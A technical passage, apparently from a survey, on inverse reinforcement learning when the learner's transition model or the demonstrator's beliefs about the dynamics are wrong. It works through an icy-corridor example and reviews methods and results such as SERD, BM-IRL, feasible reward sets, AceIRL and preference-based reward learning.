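The argument therefore shows that the learner needs assumptions that observation and a preference for simplicity cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People presumably share some of them, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so the argument does not rule out inferring a reward from flawed behaviour. It also does not establish how much the learner has to assume. In the corridor, knowing the expert's believed slip probability is enough to determine the pit penalty.

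The argument also has a technical gap, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude these languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, but what counts as reasonable is an open question.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests whether a learner can infer the demonstrator's planner from demonstrations instead of assuming one. It scores each inferred reward by having a machine plan optimally for that reward and measuring how much true reward the machine earns. Learning the planner generally gave better results than assuming an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The advantage was clear for some demonstrators who gave too much weight to immediate rewards, especially if their choices were also noisy. But in some cases without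 noise, assuming optimality worked better. The paper's explanation is that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best location still reveals that location, which was all the machine needed. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the learner inferred the bias correctly.

### Assuming that the expert knows the truth

Herman and colleagues' formulation allows the expert's belief to be false, but their experiments use the same model with the same parameters for B and T. Both sums in the likelihood then provide evidence about this model. In the corridor, the falls fix the slip probability at about 0.20, and the choices then give a penalty of about 5.

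Their aim is to learn from few demonstrations. An expert avoids places it dislikes, so the records contain few transitions there, and a model based only on counts is poor. But the avoidance is itself evidence. If an expert takes a long path around a forest, movement in the forest is probably unreliable, even if the expert never enters it. Their algorithm, simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD), uses this evidence as follows:

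1. Estimate a first transition model by counting recorded outcomes, and guess a reward.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward and model, and read off the policy.
3. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would change every Q-value, including the effects on later steps.
4. Use the results to find the direction in which the likelihood of the recorded choices and outcomes rises fastest. Move all the parameters a little in that direction and return to step 2.

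Step 3 also requires solving a set of equations, because changing the model at one square affects the value of every square that leads to it. Herman and colleagues prove that repeated updating converges to the equations' only solution.

They tested SERD on a grid made from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes to one side. In the forest, it succeeds with probability 0.3. The expert can take a shorter path through the forest or a longer but more reliable one around it. The reward has two weights, one for the brightness of the image, which favours roads, and one for reaching the goal. The transition model has 45 parameters, which all squares of the same terrain share.

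SERD needed far fewer demonstrations than standard MCE IRL to predict the expert well, and its transition model was more accurate than one based on counts. SERD also did better when the researchers transferred the reward and the model to a second image. Relative entropy IRL did worse than MCE IRL. Herman and colleagues suspect this is because it derives from the older path model, which doesn't handle random transitions properly.

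Wei and colleagues argue that SERD cannot in general recover the reward, because it cannot rule out other combinations of reward and belief. That is true of the general formulation, but the tested version is much more constrained. Its belief must also fit the recorded outcomes, and a reward with two weights cannot compensate for every change in the model.

The shared model can lead SERD to infer the wrong reward when the expert is mistaken about the dynamics. In the earlier example, where the expert believes the slip probability is 0.1 but it is really 0.2, SERD would infer a pit penalty of 2 instead of 5, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

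### Learning the belief on tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues instead assume that they can first watch the person perform tasks with known rewards. The learner uses the person's choices in those tasks to infer what they believe about the dynamics, then uses that belief to infer an unknown reward in other tasks.

In the corridor, an experimenter could replace the pit with a padded one where a fall costs a known fine of 2, which the expert cares about exactly as much as intended. The three explanations of the expert's original behaviour then make different predictions:

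| Believed slip probability | Penalty for the real pit | Goes short past the real pit | Goes short past the padded pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 33% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 33% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 33% | 33% |

We can identify the expert's belief from the last column, and then the penalty from that belief, but only if the expert has the same belief about the ice in both places.

The method, inverse soft Q-learning, gives each training task its own Q-function, while all the tasks share one B. It looks for Q-functions and a belief that minimise

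−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)²

The first sum measures how poorly the Q-functions fit the recorded actions. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation under dynamics B, so it penalises Q-values that don't follow from the belief and the known reward. The constant ρ sets the penalty's strength. The learner can reduce both sums gradually, without solving a complete planning problem for every candidate belief.

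One training task may not be enough to infer what an expert believed about the dynamics. If the expert always heads for the same target, we could explain their behaviour by assuming they believe every action they choose leads straight to it. Training on tasks with different targets rules out this explanation, because the same belief has to account for the behaviour in all of them.

Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the belief with what they call an action intent prior. It assumes that the person may confuse one action with another but expects only outcomes that some real action can produce. This suits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but it would not suit the icy corridor. Every real move there can slip, so no mixture of real moves can represent a belief that slips are rarer than they are.

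They tested both ideas on a 7 × 7 grid with 49 possible targets. The simulated users had scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. The estimated belief became more accurate with more training tasks. The action intent prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the scrambling changed from place to place.

In a continuous test, a simulated user tried to steer an object as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred that the user expected the controls to set the object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration.

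The grid experiment also gives direct evidence that joint estimation is hard. Reddy and colleagues compared their method with a variant of SERD that estimates the reward and a separate belief together, without any known rewards. The variant did better than chance but much worse than their method, which learned the belief first. They add that their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct belief is then usually too hard to find.

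In their Lunar Lander study, the researchers used nine landing sites as training tasks. The game has seven physical parameters, including engine power and game speed. They drew 100 random settings of these parameters and represented the players' belief as a set of weights on those settings. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters.

They then used the estimated belief to help the players. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that place. Players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on the seven-point scale, and they took 84 actions per minute, up from 18.

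Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that the estimated belief is accurate. But assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, so slow reactions remain an alternative explanation. The study didn't infer any human player's reward. That part of the method is supported only by experiments with simulated users whose mistakes the researchers had chosen.

The method also assumes that the rewards are known. The researchers wrote a reward for Lunar Lander that includes penalties for speed and tilt. If a player cared less about speed and tilt than those penalties imply, the learner would wrongly attribute the resulting behavior to a false belief about the dynamics.

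### Beliefs about what a robot can do

A person can also express preferences by judging a machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider people who rate a robot's behaviour but misunderstand how the robot works. Someone who thinks the robot is clumsy might give a low rating to a short route past a vase, and the robot would wrongly infer that this person likes long routes.

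Their method, generalized reward learning, infers a probability distribution over both the reward and the person's belief about the robot. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so they use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the closest match. They tested the method in simulation and with people whose beliefs about a robot were biased by its appearance. It recovered people's true preferences, whereas methods that assume correct beliefs could get them completely wrong.

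Zhang warns in *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams* that IRL may learn the opposite of what a biased person prefers. An expert who wants to avoid a pit but thinks the controls are reversed will steer into it, and a learner that assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will infer that the expert prefers to fall in.

A distribution over rewards and beliefs can represent the remaining ambiguity, but ratings don't necessarily remove it. If a person rates the short way at −0.2 and gives no other information, every pair of slip probability p̂ and penalty ĉ with p̂(1 + ĉ) = 1.2 still fits, and the learner's prior determines how likely each pair is. To remove the ambiguity, the person has to rate behaviours that depend on the slip probability and the penalty in different ways.

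*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback can reflect both what they want and what they believe about the dynamics. Standard reward learning can then treat a mistaken belief about the dynamics as a preference. The problem therefore affects learning from human feedback as well as learning from demonstrations.

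### A prior on the expert's accuracy

Wei and colleagues neither require the expert to be exactly right nor use tasks with known rewards. They add a prior that favours beliefs close to the recorded outcomes, with a number λ that sets how accurate the learner thinks the expert is:

prior ∝ exp(λ Σ log B(s'|s,a))

Multiplying this by the likelihood of the expert's choices gives the posterior, which measures how plausible each reward and belief is after seeing the data. Up to a constant, the average of its logarithm per recorded step is

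average of [log π(a|s; r, B) + λ log B(s'|s,a)]

The learner looks for the reward and belief that maximise this. Unusually, the prior depends on the data, giving more weight to beliefs that better predict the recorded outcomes. With λ = 1, the formula is the same as the likelihood that Herman and colleagues maximise when the belief and the true dynamics share parameters. Wei and colleagues instead liken SERD to their method with a tiny λ, a comparison that better fits the version of SERD with a separate belief.

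In the corridor, any λ above zero gives the same answer if the penalty is unknown. All the pairs explain the choices equally well, so even a weak prior selects the belief that best predicts the falls, which is 0.2. The inferred penalty is then right if and only if the expert's belief is accurate.

The size of λ affects the learner's estimate of the expert's belief when the reward cannot compensate for every change in that belief. Suppose the expert believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, and the learner knows the penalty is 5. The expert's choices pull the estimate towards 0.1, while the falls pull it towards 0.2. The estimate is 0.105 with λ = 0.1, 0.13 with λ = 1 and 0.18 with λ = 10. A learner with a high λ is therefore slow to detect that the expert is mistaken.

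### Estimating the reward and belief together

The method is for offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try anything in the real environment. The usual approach has two stages, which first fit a transition model to the records and then infer a reward with that model held fixed. Wei and colleagues update the two together. Their main algorithm, BM-IRL (for Bayesian model-based IRL), repeats four steps:

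1. Improve the learner's policy by planning in the current believed model.
2. Take states from the records and simulate two continuations from each. One begins with the expert's recorded action and the other with an action from the learner's policy. Both then follow the learner's policy in the believed model.
3. Change the reward so that the continuations that begin with the expert's action earn more and the others earn less.
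4. Change the believed model so that the first kind of continuation leads to better states and the second kind to worse ones, while keeping the model close to the recorded outcomes. The weight on this last requirement is λ.

Joint estimation needs a prior because steps 3 and 4 both make the expert's actions look better, one by changing the reward and the other by changing the expert's presumed belief about the dynamics. If λ is too small, the learner can explain the expert's choices by assuming the expert was implausibly optimistic about their outcomes.

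They also propose RM-IRL (robust model-based IRL), a simpler algorithm for high λ. It compares the expert's recorded trajectories directly with simulated ones from the learner. When it updates the model, it only lowers the value of the states that the learner expects to reach, and it uses the recorded outcomes for the expert.

### Why assuming an accurate expert gives a robust policy

With discounting, Wei and colleagues split the log-likelihood of the expert's choices into

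(expert's expected total reward in the real world) − (expected V at the start in the believed world) + (a correction for errors in B)

The correction is the discounted sum of γ Σ [B(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)] V(s') over the expert's steps. If λ is high, the believed model is accurate wherever the expert goes, so the correction is close to zero. The learner then maximises the first part minus the second.

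The second part is the best value that a policy could achieve in the believed world, including the entropy bonus. Changing the model to lower this value can raise the likelihood. But λ prevents changes that contradict the records, so the model can predict worse outcomes only for states and actions outside them. The learner therefore trains its policy against bad outcomes wherever data are missing, much as a robust planner does, but without anyone having to choose an uncertainty set.

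Suppose the corridor also has a door that the expert never opens, and the records don't show where it leads. A two-stage learner might guess that it leads to the goal and walk through it. But if the door did lead safely to the goal, an MCE expert who knew this would use it 52 per cent of the time. An expert who understands the building and never opens the door in 100 walks must have a reason to avoid it. The joint learner can explain this by inferring that the door leads to a worse outcome, and it then avoids the door too.

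This inference depends on the expert knowing about the door. If the expert has overlooked it, the learner becomes pessimistic about an option that may be good. The pessimism can be useful without being true, since a reward penalty for opening the door would explain the expert's behavior equally well.

Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in performance between the learner and the expert in the real environment:

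difference ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + γ(C+1)R_max √(2ε_B)/(1−γ)²

Here ε_π measures how badly the learner's policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_B is the average KL divergence between the true and believed dynamics on the expert's data. C limits how much more often the learner visits any state and action than the expert does, and R_max is the largest possible reward plus the largest possible entropy bonus. The second term shows why model accuracy matters so much over long horizons, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, C = 1 and ε_B = 0.001, it is about 885, although no two policies can differ by more than 200.

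### Results in a grid and with simulated robots

Wei and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid where an expert walks from the bottom left corner to the top right. The learner had 100 trajectories of 50 steps and expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the target. The true probability was 1 for the top right corner:

| Learner | Estimated probability for the true target |
|---|---|
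| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

All four learners correctly gave this corner the highest reward. The two with the larger λ gave high rewards only to nearby squares, while the other two also gave them to squares much further away.

The grid allows no diagonal moves, but the inferred models of the expert's beliefs sometimes included them. In the two-stage learner's models, these moves pointed in random directions. With λ = 0.001, the joint learner's models included many that pointed towards the goal, an optimistic belief that a weak prior permits. These became less common as λ increased.

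The main tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each robot, the learner had 10 expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of transitions, which differed in quality and in how well they covered the expert's behaviour, for a total of nine settings. The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds and weighted the accuracy term 100 times as heavily as the term that makes the model pessimistic.

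At least one of the two new algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The alternatives included ML-IRL, a two-stage method that explicitly penalises the learner for entering poorly known states. ML-IRL was clearly better only for HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" data, which cover little of the expert's behaviour. Wei and colleagues suggest that their pessimistic model was too conservative there. They took the alternatives' scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning all the methods under identical conditions.

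BM-IRL did better than RM-IRL in seven settings, but its training was less stable, and its performance sometimes switched between nearly optimal and mediocre. When the pessimistic term had too little weight, the policy severely exploited errors in the model, so the accuracy prior alone is not enough for robustness in practice.

These experiments measured how well a robot moved, not whether the learner had found the right reward or belief. The experts were also competent, so a high λ was appropriate. Wei and colleagues leave priors for biased human demonstrators to future work. With a high λ, their learner would treat a Lunar Lander player who misjudges gravity as someone who understands it, and would have to attribute the crashes to the player's preferences.

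## Inferring rewards from dynamics estimated on limited data

Suppose a learner estimates T̂ from transition counts, the expert knows the true dynamics, and the records are accurate. Then T̂ is wrong only because the data are limited, and statistics can bound the likely error. How the learner can handle the error depends on whether it can collect more data.

### How wrong the counts can be

Suppose the learner tries one action n times. With probability at least 1−δ, the ℓ1 distance between the observed frequencies of the next states and their true probabilities is at most

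√(2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n)

where S is the number of possible next states. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a confidence radius of this kind.

The derivation uses the fact that half the ℓ1 distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a single set exceeds its true probability by more than t with a chance of at most exp(−2nt²). There are 2^S sets, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2^S exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ, solving for t and doubling the result gives the radius.

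In the icy corridor, "forward" can lead to three squares. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the radius is about 0.10. The typical error is about 0.03, but the radius is larger because it must also cover unlucky samples. If d_dyn is 0.10, γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the earlier performance bound permits a loss of about 9 on a value range of 20. The radius is proportional to 1/√n, so reducing the permitted loss to 1 requires about 82,000 samples.

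Those figures are for one action, but d_dyn is the maximum over all state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, the learner needs 1,000 samples of each and has to divide δ by 100, which raises the radius to 0.14. Knowing where an action can lead also reduces the radius. If "forward" might lead to any of 100 squares, the radius for that one action is 0.38.

The error in the inferred reward depends on the transition model only through (T − T̂)V. For a fixed V, the learner only has to estimate the average of V over next states, so the number of possible next states doesn't matter. With 1,000 samples, the learner can estimate this average to within 0.86 if V has a range of 20. The bound from the ℓ1 radius is 1.0 with three possible next states and 3.8 with 100.

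### The set of rewards that fit

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the effect of an error in T̂ depends partly on which one the algorithm selects. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, avoid this complication by studying all the compatible rewards together. This collection is the feasible reward set. For an optimal expert, it contains every reward of the form

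r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a)

Here V can be any function of the state, and ζ(s,a) measures how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others. An optimal expert's behaviour does not reveal how large it is for those other actions.

Replacing T with T̂ while keeping V and ζ fixed changes a reward by γ(T − T̂)V, the term in the earlier error formula. Metelli and colleagues prove that every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most the size of this change plus a term for errors in the estimated policy. The same holds from the estimated set to the true set.

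This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative result, because Metelli and colleagues limit the size of rewards, and therefore of V, while the counterexamples need enormous rewards. Metelli and colleagues also guarantee only that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one, so an algorithm may still select a different reward from that set.

In the simplified corridor, suppose the slip probability p is 0.2, the pit penalty c is 5, and the learner knows the other rewards. The expert is optimal and always takes the detour, which is worth 0.5. The detour is the best choice whenever c is at least 0.5/p − 1, so the feasible penalties are 1.5 or more. If the learner estimates p̂ = 0.1, they start at 4, and if it estimates p̂ = 0.4, they start at 0.25. All three sets contain the true penalty, but the learner with p̂ = 0.1 would have wrongly excluded a true penalty of 2. After 1,000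 test walks along the short way, the radius allows an error of about 0.05 in p, which puts the lower limit somewhere between 1.0 and 2.3.

Errors about the expert's policy can have a more abrupt effect. If the estimated policy wrongly takes the short way, the learner infers that the penalty is at most 1.5 instead of at least 1.5. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible set "unstable" because changing the expert's action in a single state can reduce a continuum of rewards to one.

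Metelli and colleagues also study what happens when a machine uses the reward in a second environment with known dynamics. They have to assume that every reward that explains the expert's behavior in the first environment would also explain it in the second. The corridor violates this assumption. A penalty of 20 explains the expert's detour at a slip probability of 0.2. At 0.05, the short way is better under the true penalty of 5, but a machine with a penalty of 20 would still take the detour. More samples of the ice would not help, because the expert's choice sets no upper limit on the penalty.

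*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) adds a shaping term to the reward, computed from the learned transition model T̂. It proves that the resulting loss of performance vanishes as the model's error approaches zero. This guarantee is useful when there is plenty of data, but otherwise the shaping term adds its own error, because shaping averaged under T̂ cancels only under T̂.

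### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

The learner has to gather its own data to learn about ice that the expert avoids. Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner can sample any action in any state on request, but a robot usually has to travel to a state before it can try an action there.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces an algorithm for this harder problem, called AceIRL. Each task lasts H steps, and the learner can see which action the expert would take in the states it reaches. The simplest version works as follows:

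1. Estimate the transition model and the expert's policy by counting.
2. Calculate an uncertainty for the reward of each state and action. It depends on the largest possible reward and the number of steps left, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.
3. Treat this uncertainty as if it were a reward, and plan a policy that collects as much of it as possible.
4. Follow that policy for a number of episodes, then return to step 1. Stop when the total uncertainty that any policy could collect from the start is small enough.

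This takes at most on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the task, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest reward and ε is the permitted loss. The same bound holds for a learner that can sample any state and action on request.

The simple version has two weaknesses. It visits places that are uncertain now, even if a few visits would settle them, and it explores routes that no good policy would use. The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, and it considers only policies that could still be optimal. For example, the learner doesn't need to measure the ice in a corridor that would be a poor choice even without ice.

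The researchers tested AceIRL in simulation with 50 random seeds. In one environment, Four Paths, the learner starts where four chains of states meet, and only one chain leads to a reward. The table shows the average number of samples each method needed to bring its loss below 40 per cent of the difference between the best and worst policies. Both versions of AceIRL updated their plans every 50 episodes.

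| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL, simple version | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| AceIRL, full version | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Uniform sampling on request | 1,900 | 1,980 |

In Four Paths, the simple version did worse than random exploration, so exploring where uncertainty is high is not enough by itself. The full version's advantage shrank when it updated its plan less often. With 200 episodes between updates, it needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths. In three smaller environments, it had little or no advantage over random exploration. The last row shows how many fewer samples the learner needs when it doesn't have to travel, although the theoretical bounds are the same.

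These results measure the performance of a policy that the learner planned with its estimated transition model. Errors in the reward and in T̂ can cancel in such a test, as they did in the corridor, so a low loss doesn't prove that the inferred reward is accurate. The sample counts also weight every observation equally, although some are more dangerous to collect. For example, a robot may fall into a pit while measuring the ice beside it.

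### When no new data can be gathered

In offline IRL, the learner has only a fixed dataset. Its transition model is least accurate where the data are sparse, and planning with the model tends to favor those regions.

Suppose there are ten shortcuts past the pit. Each has a slip probability of 0.2 and a true value of −0.2, while the detour is worth 0.5. The records contain five walks along each shortcut. Each shortcut has a 33 per cent chance of showing no falls, so there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one looks perfectly safe. The planner estimates that this shortcut is worth 1 and takes it. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the highest one, which is usually too high.

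The same error affects the inferred reward. If an MCE expert takes the apparently safe shortcut 33 per cent of the time, the learner has to infer a spurious penalty of 1.2 for walking there, as it did earlier when p̂ was 0. In states the expert never visits, no expert choices can correct the model's overly optimistic predictions, so the planner can exploit them.

Conservative methods, such as ML-IRL, subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty in the transition model. One choice of penalty is half the confidence radius times the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes. In this example, subtracting it is equivalent to planning for the worst slip probability in the confidence interval. With the true pit penalty, the gap is 6. For a shortcut that has been walked safely five times, the uncertainty penalty is about 4, so the planner avoids it.

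This caution also makes the learner miss some good options. A shortcut with a slip probability of 0.02 is worth 0.88, more than the detour. Even if the learner estimates that probability exactly right, with only 100 walks the uncertainty penalty is 0.89 and the planner rejects the shortcut. After 1,000 walks the penalty falls to 0.28, and the planner accepts it.

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the penalty affects only the plan. In IRL, the learner also has to decide whether to include it in its model of the expert. Suppose that the learner knows the slip probability is 0.2, but still applies an uncertainty penalty of 0.28 to the short way. If it assumes that the expert plans with this penalty too, it solves

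0.8 − 0.2ĉ − 0.28 = −0.2

and infers a pit penalty of 3.6 instead of 5. The uncertainty penalty has explained part of the expert's caution, so less remains for the pit to explain. The learner still imitates the expert perfectly as long as it plans with the same penalty. But if somebody later supplies an accurate model and removes the uncertainty penalty, the machine will take the short way at slip probabilities up to 0.109, when the true limit is 0.083. Conservative inference can therefore produce a reckless reward, just as an overestimated slip probability did.

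If the learner instead infers the reward without the uncertainty penalty and adds that penalty only when planning, it finds the correct pit penalty. Its policy is more cautious than the expert's and takes the short way 27 per cent of the time instead of 33. This approach seems better for preference elicitation when the model is accurate where the expert acted.

Where the model is poor, including the penalty during inference can help because it gives another explanation for the expert's reluctance. On the shortcut with no recorded falls, with an uncertainty penalty of 1.2, the learner would no longer infer that the expert dislikes walking there. The penalty of 4 would overcorrect, leading the learner to infer a bonus of about 2.8 for using the shortcut. The size of the penalty is therefore part of the behavioural model, and it can't be checked from the expert's choices alone.

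A penalty cannot make up for missing information. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives a condition under which a set of learned rewards transfers to another environment. For each state and action that a policy uses in the new environment, the relevant ratio is how often it does so divided by how often the data-collecting policy did so in the old one. The average of these ratios must be bounded. If a policy spends half its time beside the pit and the data-collecting policy spent 1 per cent of its time there, the ratio is 50. If the data-collecting policy never went there, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

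### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Records often come from several people, none of them an expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the feasible reward set to this case. They assume that the learner knows an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The learner rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit, and keeps the rest.

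A poor demonstrator can provide information that an optimal one can't. In the corridor, suppose the learner knows that Ann always takes the detour and loses at most 0.1 per walk compared with the best choice, while Ben always takes the short way and loses at most 0.8. With a slip probability of 0.2, Ann's behaviour implies that the pit penalty is at least 1. Ben's implies that it is at most 5.5, because a larger penalty would make him lose more than 0.8 per walk.

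The result still depends on the transition model. With p̂ = 0.1, the penalty must lie between 3 and 12, which includes the true value of 5. With p̂ = 0.4, the upper bound falls to 2.25, so the learner excludes the true penalty. Under the true penalty, Ben's shortfall is 0.7, but the learner calculates it as 1.9, which is above his limit of 0.8. To avoid this, the learner could raise each demonstrator's limit by the largest error that T̂ might cause in the calculated shortfall, which is at least 1.2 for Ben. The feasible set would then be larger, but it would contain the true reward.

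Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. They also show that the remaining rewards can all favour the optimal policy even if nobody demonstrates anything close to it, provided that the demonstrators' different mistakes rule out enough alternatives.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The score was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were evaluated under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy baseline, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The baseline fitted the pooled behaviour, so it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as preferences. Moves in this grid were deterministic, so the test provides little evidence about how the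 method copes with an inaccurate transition model.

They also give an offline version for large problems, with neural networks for the reward and the value function. It looks for a reward that separates the demonstrators from a weak baseline policy, and penalises violations of the shortfall limits and the Bellman conditions. The algorithm can check the Bellman conditions only for recorded states and actions, so an action that nobody took could appear optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest an additional penalty that makes such actions look worse than the best available one. This is a conservative assumption about the reward, whereas the uncertainty penalty concerns the transition model. The assumption will be wrong if the demonstrators have all overlooked a good option.

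In a test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, each of five demonstrators knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the shortfall limits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, just as a wrong transition model can.

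### Preferences between recorded outcomes

A person can also compare two recorded trajectories and choose the better one. The usual behavioural model for such data, known as Bradley–Terry, is

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories. The formula contains no transition model. A demonstrator has to choose before knowing the outcome, so the choice depends on what the demonstrator expects. A rater who watches a complete recording already knows what happened.

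Suppose one recording shows someone taking the detour, worth 0.5, and another shows someone falling into the pit. If the penalty is 5, the rater prefers the detour 99.6 per cent of the time. The learner can work out the penalty from this frequency without knowing how slippery the ice is. The estimate is not very precise, because only about 4 in 1,000 comparisons favour the fall. With 1,000 comparisons, it would typically be off by about 0.5.

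This advantage depends on raters judging the outcome. If they instead judge whether the decision was sensible, their beliefs about the ice matter again, as in Shaheen and colleagues' work on human feedback.

Ni and Lai's algorithm estimates the reward in the same way whether or not the transition model is known, and uses the model only to choose a policy. An adversary can flip some of the preference labels, but the recorded states are accurate. In a small simulated task with 20 flipped labels, the total loss over 6,000 episodes was about 2,600–2,700 when the transitions were known and about 3,560–3,630 when the algorithm had to learn them.

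The policy is optimised for the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 20 per cent, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the dynamics. If a disaster with a loss of 1 has a probability below 0.2, an error of 0.01 in that probability changes the average loss over the worst 20 per cent by 0.05. The algorithm still plans with the most favourable transition model in its confidence set. This is reasonable for a learner that can keep collecting data, because it can correct the model when results are worse than predicted. An offline learner has to be pessimistic because it can't collect new data to correct its model.

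### When the recordings leave out the state

Learning rewards from preferences also depends on the transition model when the recordings don't show the full state. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that sees only noisy observations. It estimates the probability of each hidden state with a learned model, then fits a reward to those probabilities. Errors in the model therefore lead to errors in the probabilities, and so in the reward.

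In a foggy version of the corridor, the recordings show which way a person went but not whether they fell. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that preferences follow the expected rewards under the true dynamics. The rater therefore values the short way at −0.2 and the detour at 0.5, and prefers the short way 33 per cent of the time. A learner with p̂ = 0.1 again infers a pit penalty of 11, so preferences have the same ambiguity as demonstrations when falls are not recorded.

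Over a long recording, errors can accumulate, because the learner's estimate of the current state depends on its estimate of the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action. A high overlap means that the influence of past states fades quickly. The number κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the limit on the accumulated error is twice the limit on the error that one step adds.

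The condition fails for a pit that nobody can leave. Someone in the pit stays there and someone on a safe bank stays there too, so their next states don't overlap, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. A learner may still do well in one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Their bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons, N, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second comes from the inaccurate model, and the third from a regularisation term that keeps the estimate stable. When the error in the estimated states is small, their choice of regularisation makes the sum of the second and third parts proportional to the square root of that error, so the learner has to cut the error to a quarter to halve the sum.

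The constants make the bound very loose. The first part includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward and is about 22,000 when that total is only 5. The bound is more useful for showing which kind of data the learner needs. More comparisons directly reduce only the first part. In the foggy corridor, a learner with p̂ = 0.1 would still infer a penalty of 11 after a million comparisons, but recordings that showed who fell would let it correct its estimate of the slip probability.

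## Observing the expert under several different dynamics

Many combinations of slip probability p and pit penalty c fit the expert's choices in the corridor equally well. More data about the ice improves the learner's transition model but doesn't distinguish between these combinations. They predict different choices on slipperier ice, so the learner can tell them apart by watching the same expert in a second, slipperier corridor.

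### A second corridor

Suppose the learner doesn't know the slip probability p in the first corridor, but knows that it is 20 percentage points higher in the second. Everything else is the same. The expert takes the short way 33 per cent of the time in the first corridor and 13 per cent in the second, so the short way is worth 0.7 less than the detour in one and 1.9 less in the other. Since the detour is worth 0.5, the learner has two equations:

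1 − p(1 + c) = −0.2

1 − (p + 0.2)(1 + c) = −1.4

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2(1 + c) = 1.2, so the learner finds that c = 5, and then that p = 0.2, without measuring the ice in either corridor.

If the learner instead believes the difference is only 10 points, the same subtraction gives 0.1(1 + c) = 1.2, so it infers c = 11 and p = 0.1. This wrong answer explains the expert's choices in both corridors perfectly, so watching more walks would not expose it. A learner with one corridor infers the same penalty when it assumes p̂ = 0.1. With the second corridor, the learner no longer has to assume how slippery the ice is, but it must assume how much slipperier one floor is than the other. That helps if the difference is easier to know. For example, a faulty sensor that adds 5 points to every reading would do no harm, because the difference would stay the same.

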